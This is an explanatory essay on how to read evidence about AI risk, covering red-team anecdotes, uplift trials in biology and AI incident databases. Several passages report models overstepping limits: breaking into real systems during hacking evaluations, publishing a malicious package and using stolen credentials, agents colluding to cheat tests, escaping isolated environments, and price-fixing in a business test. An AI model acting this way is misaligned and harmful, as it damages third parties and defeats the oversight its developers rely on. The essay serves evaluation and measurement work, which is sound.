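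Counting exploited flaws is also different from counting attacks. A flaw that a spy agency used once and a flaw that criminals used against 100,000 websites each add one entry to the list, while an intrusion that begins with a fake job interview may not add any.

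## What do striking episodes from red-team tests show?

Testers in a laboratory, unlike observers of a real attack, decide how many attempts to make and can read a log of every one. They could always publish the denominator, but the episodes that become famous often circulate without it. Many first appear in the system cards that developers publish with new models. In an example Anthropic gives from its own cards, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. The episode shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it does.

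### From a thousand conversations to one transcript

To find such an episode, testers write scenarios that might bring out bad behavior, such as a task that nobody can complete honestly, and run each one many times with variations. Anthropic has automated much of this search. One model acts as the auditor, simulating the surroundings and trying to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model grades the transcripts, and people read the ones it flags. The system card then includes a few episodes, chosen because they illustrate the problem clearly.

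Red-teaming is a sensible way to find weaknesses. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including an example. A tester who knows where to look may find one in an afternoon, and the developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how common it is.

The same search gives a poor estimate of frequency, partly because the scenarios are unusual and partly because of luck. Suppose testers run 40 scenarios 25 times each, and the model misbehaves in 2% of runs in every scenario. There is a 98% chance that at least one scenario will produce two or more bad runs, a rate of at least 8%. A system card that reports only the worst scenario will therefore almost always overstate the rate at least fourfold. The testers could avoid this error by running the chosen scenario again and reporting only the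 new runs.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled how worst cases can also understate danger. Testers usually report the highest level of danger that any of their tests revealed. If no test can reveal more danger than the model poses, this result is a lower bound, and on average it is too low. Suppose a model's true level is 10, and r measures how thoroughly the tests cover each level. The chance that every result falls below a threshold y is then exp[−r(10 − y)]. If r is 0.5, the testers have a 37% chance of failing to notice that the model has passed level 8, and their highest result falls two levels short on average. The worst case can therefore understate what a model is able to do, even when it exaggerates how often the model misbehaves.

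### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations in total.

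The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most alarming case, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

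Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. Dividing seven by 141,006 would be wrong because the two numbers come from different searches. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because Anthropic had added transcripts in which a break-in was very unlikely.

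Neither figure is the chance that Claude will attack a real system when it has an open connection and cannot solve its exercise, because calculating that would require a count of the runs under those conditions. The seven runs are also weaker evidence than seven independent runs, because four came from the same exercise and hit the same company. The scan may also have missed some incidents. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the scan.

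The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges in July. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that 10 of the 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, 19 in all. That is 8.2% of runs, about 1,900 times Anthropic's first figure. (Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 15.6%, but some runs contained more than one action.)

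Much of this gap comes from what the two organizations counted. AISI gave its models internet access on purpose and counted attempts, all of which failed. Anthropic counted only actual break-ins, and its denominator included runs in which internet access was merely possible. The 8.2% is also an average over seven very different models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

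Google and Meta have published less. Google said Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Meta confirmed one case (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Press reports of the two statements don't include the number of runs. Huo called Meta's statement brief and vague (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026), but Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

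The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases all involved Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, and Irregular attributed Google's case to the same issue that had affected the other laboratories. The three disclosures may therefore all reflect one mistake, which makes them weak evidence of how often test environments leak. They are better evidence of how the models behave, because models from all three developers attacked real systems when the opportunity arose. The behavior therefore isn't peculiar to Claude.

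OpenAI's case has more numbers, but the total number of agents in the test is still missing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board during the week that OpenAI defined as the incident. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, while people had previously thought it was one or two. If all the attackers used the board, about 58% of its users joined the attack. Calculating a rate for the whole test would also require the number of agents that never used the board. The 700 cases are also not independent failures, because the agents exchanged messages and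 files and worked together for days on cheating the test.

| Tester | Break-ins or attempts | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 6 runs | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 runs | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI | 10 runs, none successful | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| OpenAI | about 700 agents | no total | unknown |
| Google | 3 companies entered | no figure reported | unknown |
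| Meta | 1 company entered | no figure reported | unknown |
| METR | none found | no figure reported | unknown |

The last row is a null result. METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR did not give the number of runs in the announcement, so readers cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate.

### The model that stopped by itself

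Reassuring anecdotes need denominators too. In its July report, Anthropic emphasized that the newest of the three models involved, an internal research model, had identified its target as real and stopped. The company warned that this was not a controlled comparison, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

In September, Anthropic reported that when researchers reran the model many times from the point where it had stopped, it backed off in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the original run was probably lucky. Google has made a similar claim about Gemini, saying that it stopped in all three cases when it realized the companies were real. Even if the cases were independent, three out of three is compatible with a true stopping rate as low as 37%.

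Anthropic also recreated the exercise on a simulated internet, with an automated auditor. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are much higher than 1 in 23,500 because Anthropic designed the exercise to have no permitted solution, and the auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic cautioned that a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates, and that it didn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that the situation was at least partly fake, which makes the result harder to apply to the real internet.

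The comparison between models is more useful than the rates, but it also depends on the scenario. In a separate test of whether models would try to escape an isolated environment, Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had done worse than all its other production models in every one of these tests, but its chart for this test shows 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for Mythos 5.

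### What controls add to an anecdote

In their critique of research on scheming, Summerfield and colleagues objected to the reliance on anecdotes. They also argued that researchers attribute human traits to models too readily and lack a strong theory to guide their work. Anthropic's first account of the break-ins is open to the criticism about human traits. Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic concluded that Claude believed this. In September, Anthropic said it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

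Anthropic's new explanation was that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with bias. This also borrows from human psychology, but Anthropic tested it with controlled experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about the long run had stopped it from doing so.

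In another experiment, researchers replayed parts of an episode in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. They changed one detail at a time. The model acted against the company in 69% of the unmodified replays, and in 67% when they added evidence that the business was real. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of those actions only read data. A direct instruction that access was prohibited reduced it to zero. So the model responded to signs that it lacked permission, but hardly at all to signs that the target was real. A single transcript could not have shown this because it provides no comparison.

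These experiments have their own weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on models to grade the results. The replays also began partway through a transcript that could already contain harmful actions, which may have made Claude more likely to take further ones. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing versions of the situation, but they are a poor estimate of how often Claude would do such things elsewhere.

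Other researchers have given reasons to investigate single episodes closely even when nobody knows how often they happen. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to find the causes of the worst ones by running the models involved and analyzing their training data. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* argues that even if models cheat no more often as they improve, each successful attempt could do more damage.

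Both arguments are sound, and neither conflicts with Summerfield and colleagues' request for rates alongside anecdotes. One case may be enough to find a cause, such as a flawed training task, but it takes many more to learn how often that cause leads to harm.

### Tests that come with rates

AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues worked, has since published a striking case along with the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat. In that case, a model given a misconfigured test that was impossible to solve ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, so a single example does little to distinguish one model from the others. The rates showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

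AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its review of old test transcripts. People checked every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but its figures include only cases that its tool detected.

Even imperfect rates can reveal differences between models that anecdotes hide. Suppose a tester runs two models through 25 scenarios, and one cheats in 0.8% of its runs while the other cheats in 60%. One cheating transcript from each model would not show this 75-fold difference. An average over scenarios can also hide differences between the scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario should expect the 20%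 rate, not the average.

For tests of hacking ability, the computing budget matters as well as the number of attempts. AISI builds cyber ranges, practice networks for simulated attacks. Kovacs (2026), in *UK’s Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn’t Survive Its First Round*, reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult one. This shows that the models can do it, but a reader would need the number of attempts, the number of completions and the amount of computing used to judge how reliably they can. Two models with the same success rate would pose very different threats if an attempt cost $50 with one and $5,000 with the other.

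A failed test can mislead as much as a successful one. *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on breaking into a defended company network. Each model had to issue commands one at a time, without the software that usually surrounds it. Booz Allen counted only what the network's logs proved, not the models' own reports. Only Claude Mythos broke in without a stolen password and took full control.

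Booz Allen then gave the model ranked 15th an attack harness, software that supports a model during an attack, and the model matched the leader. Its earlier failure had therefore shown only what it could do alone. Anyone who had used the ranking to dismiss models as too weak to worry about would have been wrong about this one, and might have been wrong about others. Criminals can use supporting software too, so a null result without it is weak evidence of what they could achieve. Bova and colleagues described this underestimate.

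### One bad run in a thousand

A rare behavior can cause many incidents once a model is widely used. Suppose a laboratory gives a model an impossible task 1,000 times, and in one run the model breaks into an outside system. The estimated rate is 0.1%, but because it is based on a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. Now suppose customers run the model 100 million times a year and 1% of those runs, or one million, involve a similarly impossible task. At the estimated rate, the laboratory should expect about 1,000 break-ins a year, with a range from about 25 to 5,600.

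The laboratory measured the 0.1% rate only on impossible tasks, so applying it to all 100 million runs would give 100,000 break-ins, a hundred times too many. The share of real tasks that resemble the test therefore matters as much as the rate in the test. Developers can estimate this share better than outside testers because they can examine how customers use their models.

Safeguards would also reduce the number of expected break-ins. Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the protections it applies to released models, and found that its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have blocked all three incidents it examined closely. A more general safeguard in Claude Code, which checks each action before the agent takes it, would have blocked two of the three. But two out of three is compatible with a true blocking rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. In the example, a safeguard that blocked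 9% of the 1,000 expected break-ins would still let through about 900, and one that blocked 99% would let through about 10.

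## What do trials that publish their failures find?

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who use AI with similar people who work without it. Suppose 12 of 40 people finish a task with AI. If 12 of 40 similar people finish it without AI, the uplift is zero. If only 3 do, AI has quadrupled the success rate.

A randomized uplift trial provides the comparison. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a group with AI or a control group without it, so the groups (called arms) differ in talent and experience only by chance. They choose the main outcome in advance, so they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards, and they count people who drop out as failures. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true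 ratios reasonably compatible with the results.

The control group can usually search the internet. Anthropic has argued that researchers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, and most would-be attackers can use a search engine.

Many of the public trials are in biology, because people fear that AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the research institute RAND, describes a trial on hacking with 157 participants. The early biology trials compared written plans. In 2024, RAND found that plans made with one chatbot scored slightly worse than plans made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly better. That year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the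 average score was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Few companies followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial had groups of eight to ten people.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A plan that looks good on paper may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested this in a pilot with five people using ChatGPT and the internet and five using the internet alone. One more person finished in the ChatGPT group than in the other. If ChatGPT made no difference, a one-person gap between equal groups would favor the ChatGPT group half the time.

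*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research organization Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed the core of a process for making a virus, and the trial used a harmless virus. Everyone had the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with their safety filters off. GPT-5 was added in August. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

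| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core task: cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Core task: molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Core task: virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
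| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The trial found no statistically significant effect of AI on novices' success in making a virus, but it could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The interval for the main outcome, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%.

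The interval is so wide because so few people succeeded. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in the logarithm of a risk ratio is

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two arms and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants. Here a is 4 and b is 5, so 1/a and 1/b are much larger than the other two terms. Two more successes in the AI arm would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, and the headline from "slightly worse" to "slightly better." With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would have been about 0.53 to 1.18, which would have ruled out a doubling.

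Some of the other results favor AI. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the control arm, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four separate tasks after the main outcome without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if AI had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one would look significant could be up to about 19%.

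They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had fixed in advance. When they divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI arm did better at 21. Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, called such results a positive trend. The results are some evidence of a modest benefit, but much weaker evidence than if the steps were independent, since anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

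### Why a trial may find nothing

A null result can mean that AI doesn't help, but it can also mean that the trial was too small, the task was too hard for both arms, the model was out of date, or the participants used it badly. The last four explanations are all plausible for Active Site's trial.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, which would have given a trial of 150 people a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a companion survey, in which experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. Both the researchers and the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were. Hong and colleagues report that, at the control arm's actual success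 rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 350 people in each arm.

The power also determines how much a null result should change a reader's mind. If AI doubled the odds, the trial would miss it 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would give a null result about 95% of the time. A null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling. It is about 3.5 times as likely under no effect as under a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely would now put the chance of no effect at about 60%.

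A task can also be too easy to show a large effect. In the control arm, 77.6% of participants passed the pipetting task, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if everyone in the AI arm had passed.

It is harder to assess whether participants used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues estimated that heavier use went with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. They took this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but it is another null result that cannot exclude a large effect. Participants who were struggling may also have used the models more, which would hide a benefit.

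There is better evidence that the models themselves were at fault. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of the cloning task by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, based on chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI arm as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most people had failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan, and up to 41% of those 29 succeeded.

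Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. If a better model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm would have completed the task, compared with 14 of 76 in the control arm. The risk ratio would have been about 1.75. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about models that give better advice.

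To show that AI has no important effect, researchers would have to decide in advance what size of uplift matters and then obtain a confidence interval that lies entirely below it. A nonsignificant difference is not enough, yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on one. Beam's developer asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, to test whether Beam, a new model, helped more than Kimi K3, an existing one. The difference was not significant. The report acknowledges the small sample and an outlier, yet says "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift." The trial compared the two models only with each other, so it could have found no difference even if both had tripled people's chances of success. The small sample is also a problem, because if ten people used a model and none produced a workable plan, the true success rate could still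 be as high as 26%.

### Better answers, but not always better laboratory work

Tests of biological knowledge suggest a much greater danger than Active Site's trial does. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in Active Site's trial had access to o3, but about 95% of them failed to complete the core tasks.

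Novices can pass on some of this knowledge if the task stays on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of 57 novices using models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to about 17% with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

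That study and Active Site's trial used models of the same generation, so the models' age can't explain why only one found a large effect. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A participant answering a question on a screen can copy the model's answer, while a participant in a laboratory also has to recognize bad advice, handle the equipment and notice when an experiment is going wrong. Participants in both arms of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something.

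Knowledge tests also become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions no longer distinguish between models, although recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. Newer tests are meant to be more realistic. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. But the criteria were based on what each laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could have scored badly.

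Experts who try a model can find faults that a knowledge test misses, but they can't observe how they would have done without it. In a September 2026 exercise, Anthropic had five teams plan a defense against an engineered crop disease using Claude Mythos 5.1. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way, so this remains an opinion. Active Site's trial is a reason to be careful with such opinions, because over its eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did.

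### What newer models have changed

Newer models have helped people write better plans. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people using Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also scored significantly better overall than a control group of six people who had only the internet.

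None of the Mythos group's protocols would have worked, since even the best contained two of the errors. Zero successes among 12 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. The average error counts are uncertain too. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. But they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, so the difference could reflect the conditions or chance.

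In a second trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model's help. But this trial had no control group, so the graders had to guess how much the model had contributed.

The largest trial of 2026 compared 527 teams' plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that uplift was below the researchers' threshold of concern overall, slightly above it for radiological weapons, and least worrying for biological ones. A result below the threshold can still mean that AI gave some help. The trial's size makes it more informative than one with 20 people, but it too measured planning, not laboratory work.

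Developers may run fewer trials as models become more capable. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 with human participants had no internet-only control group, and the company says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art. It already applies strict safeguards on the assumption that such models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so a trial might not change its decision. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgments may be right, and caution is reasonable when the evidence is incomplete, but they don't provide the missing success rates.

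In their November reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost. A repeat of Active Site's trial at the same size would probably miss a twofold uplift again if the tasks were equally hard. But it would almost certainly detect a fivefold uplift, which the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents associated with twice the risk of a human-caused outbreak.

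## What do counts of AI incidents measure?

AI systems in ordinary use have no trial protocol to set the number of users or require them to report the results. Claims that AI is causing increasing harm therefore tend to rest on incident databases, which take most of their cases from the news.

Volunteers supply the cases for the AI Incident Database (AIID), typically by submitting an article about an incident through a web form. An editor then decides whether the article describes an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database held 962 incidents in March 2025, drawn from 4,743 reports. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one, so the total depends partly on how much time a few people have.

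The number of new entries also depends on when people have time to add them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and Atherton counted another 148 from May to July. New entries rose 36%, but harm did not necessarily rise, because many entries describe events from earlier months.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It takes groups of related articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 14,530 entries in the OECD monitor and 1,460 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD total included 5,312 hazards, as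 well as duplicates. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed a month after a death can become a second entry for the same incident.

The monitor can also log general stories about AI harm, so a total of its entries may include reports that are themselves counts of incidents. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), logged in March, covers a study that counted nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents misbehaving. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), logged in August, covers a monthly total from the same project.

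The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Dividing by AI news is a reasonable way to adjust for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it doesn't show how often AI use causes harm. That would require dividing by the amount of AI use.

### Six chances to disappear

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a database. As an example of a harm that would probably go unrecorded, they give a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain neighborhoods. The table shows how each filter could exclude such a case.

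| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Applicants never learn that their scores were unfair |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes AI as the cause | The bank blames a clerk |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The bank deletes its logs |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The bank keeps its internal review private |
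| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors see a general problem, not an incident |

An incident must pass all six filters to enter the database, so the probabilities multiply. If a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each filter, it has a 53% chance of passing all six. If the credit-scoring case has a 30% chance at each, its overall chance is 0.07%. The chatbot reply is then 729 times as likely to enter the database, although it is only three times as likely to pass any one filter.

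Companies seldom disclose their own AI incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Databases therefore depend on journalists, victims and lawyers, who notice some harms much more than others. An MIT tracker that classifies the AIID's cases shows that the systems involved were most often built to make deepfake videos. Deepfakes are unusually easy to notice and to blame on AI, so they may be overrepresented in the database. MIT warns of sampling bias and calls the patterns only indicative.

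### How counts can double while AI gets safer

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

Exposure could be measured in uses, miles or conversations. The six filters together determine how likely an incident is to be recorded. In this invented example, all three quantities change from one year to the next.

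| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.4 | × 0.4 |
| Total harms | 10,000 | 16,000 | × 1.6 |
| Chance that a harm is recorded | 1% | 1.25% | × 1.25 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

The count has doubled, although each use is 60% less likely to cause harm. The system is safer for any one user, but it harms 6,000 more people a year, so a regulator would be right to worry. Someone who knew only that the count had doubled could not work out either fact, which is the ambiguity Santoro complained about.

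### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these quantities using public data. The analyst begins by writing a monitoring question with four parts: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes the subject to harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. For the Replit incident, the analyst might ask in how many coding-assistant sessions (subject) with access to a live database (opportunity) the assistant deletes data without permission (risk event) each year (timeframe). To write the question, the analyst has to choose a denominator before looking for a numerator.

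The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two consecutive periods. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as surveys and web traffic. Tier 3 is a range supplied by experts. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. Confidence in the final result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker estimate.

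Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per exposure, and the two trends together determine the classification.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A case is unclassifiable if the evidence cannot establish a trend. To allow for uncertainty, the analyst gives each estimate X a factor u, meaning the true value has a 95% chance of lying between X/u and uX. A computer then draws many random sets of values for the four estimates and classifies each set. The method moves some of the resulting probability to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend differs between sets.

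### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case compares 2024 with 2025 and covers conversations with a chatbot in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The databases gave very different answers. In the AIID, a language model found two matching entries for 2024, representing two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were individual cases. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two other entries: a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote suicide and other harms. But people who show signs of suicidal thinking belong in the denominator, since they are the people a chatbot could fail, so OpenAI's figure measured exposure and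 helped to inflate the count of harms.

The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. Recorded harm therefore grew fourfold, almost tenfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the database and how carefully it was cleaned.

For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues turned to tier 2. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to their estimate of weekly American chatbot users, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. That gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's tests of its models, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until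 July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The result was about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

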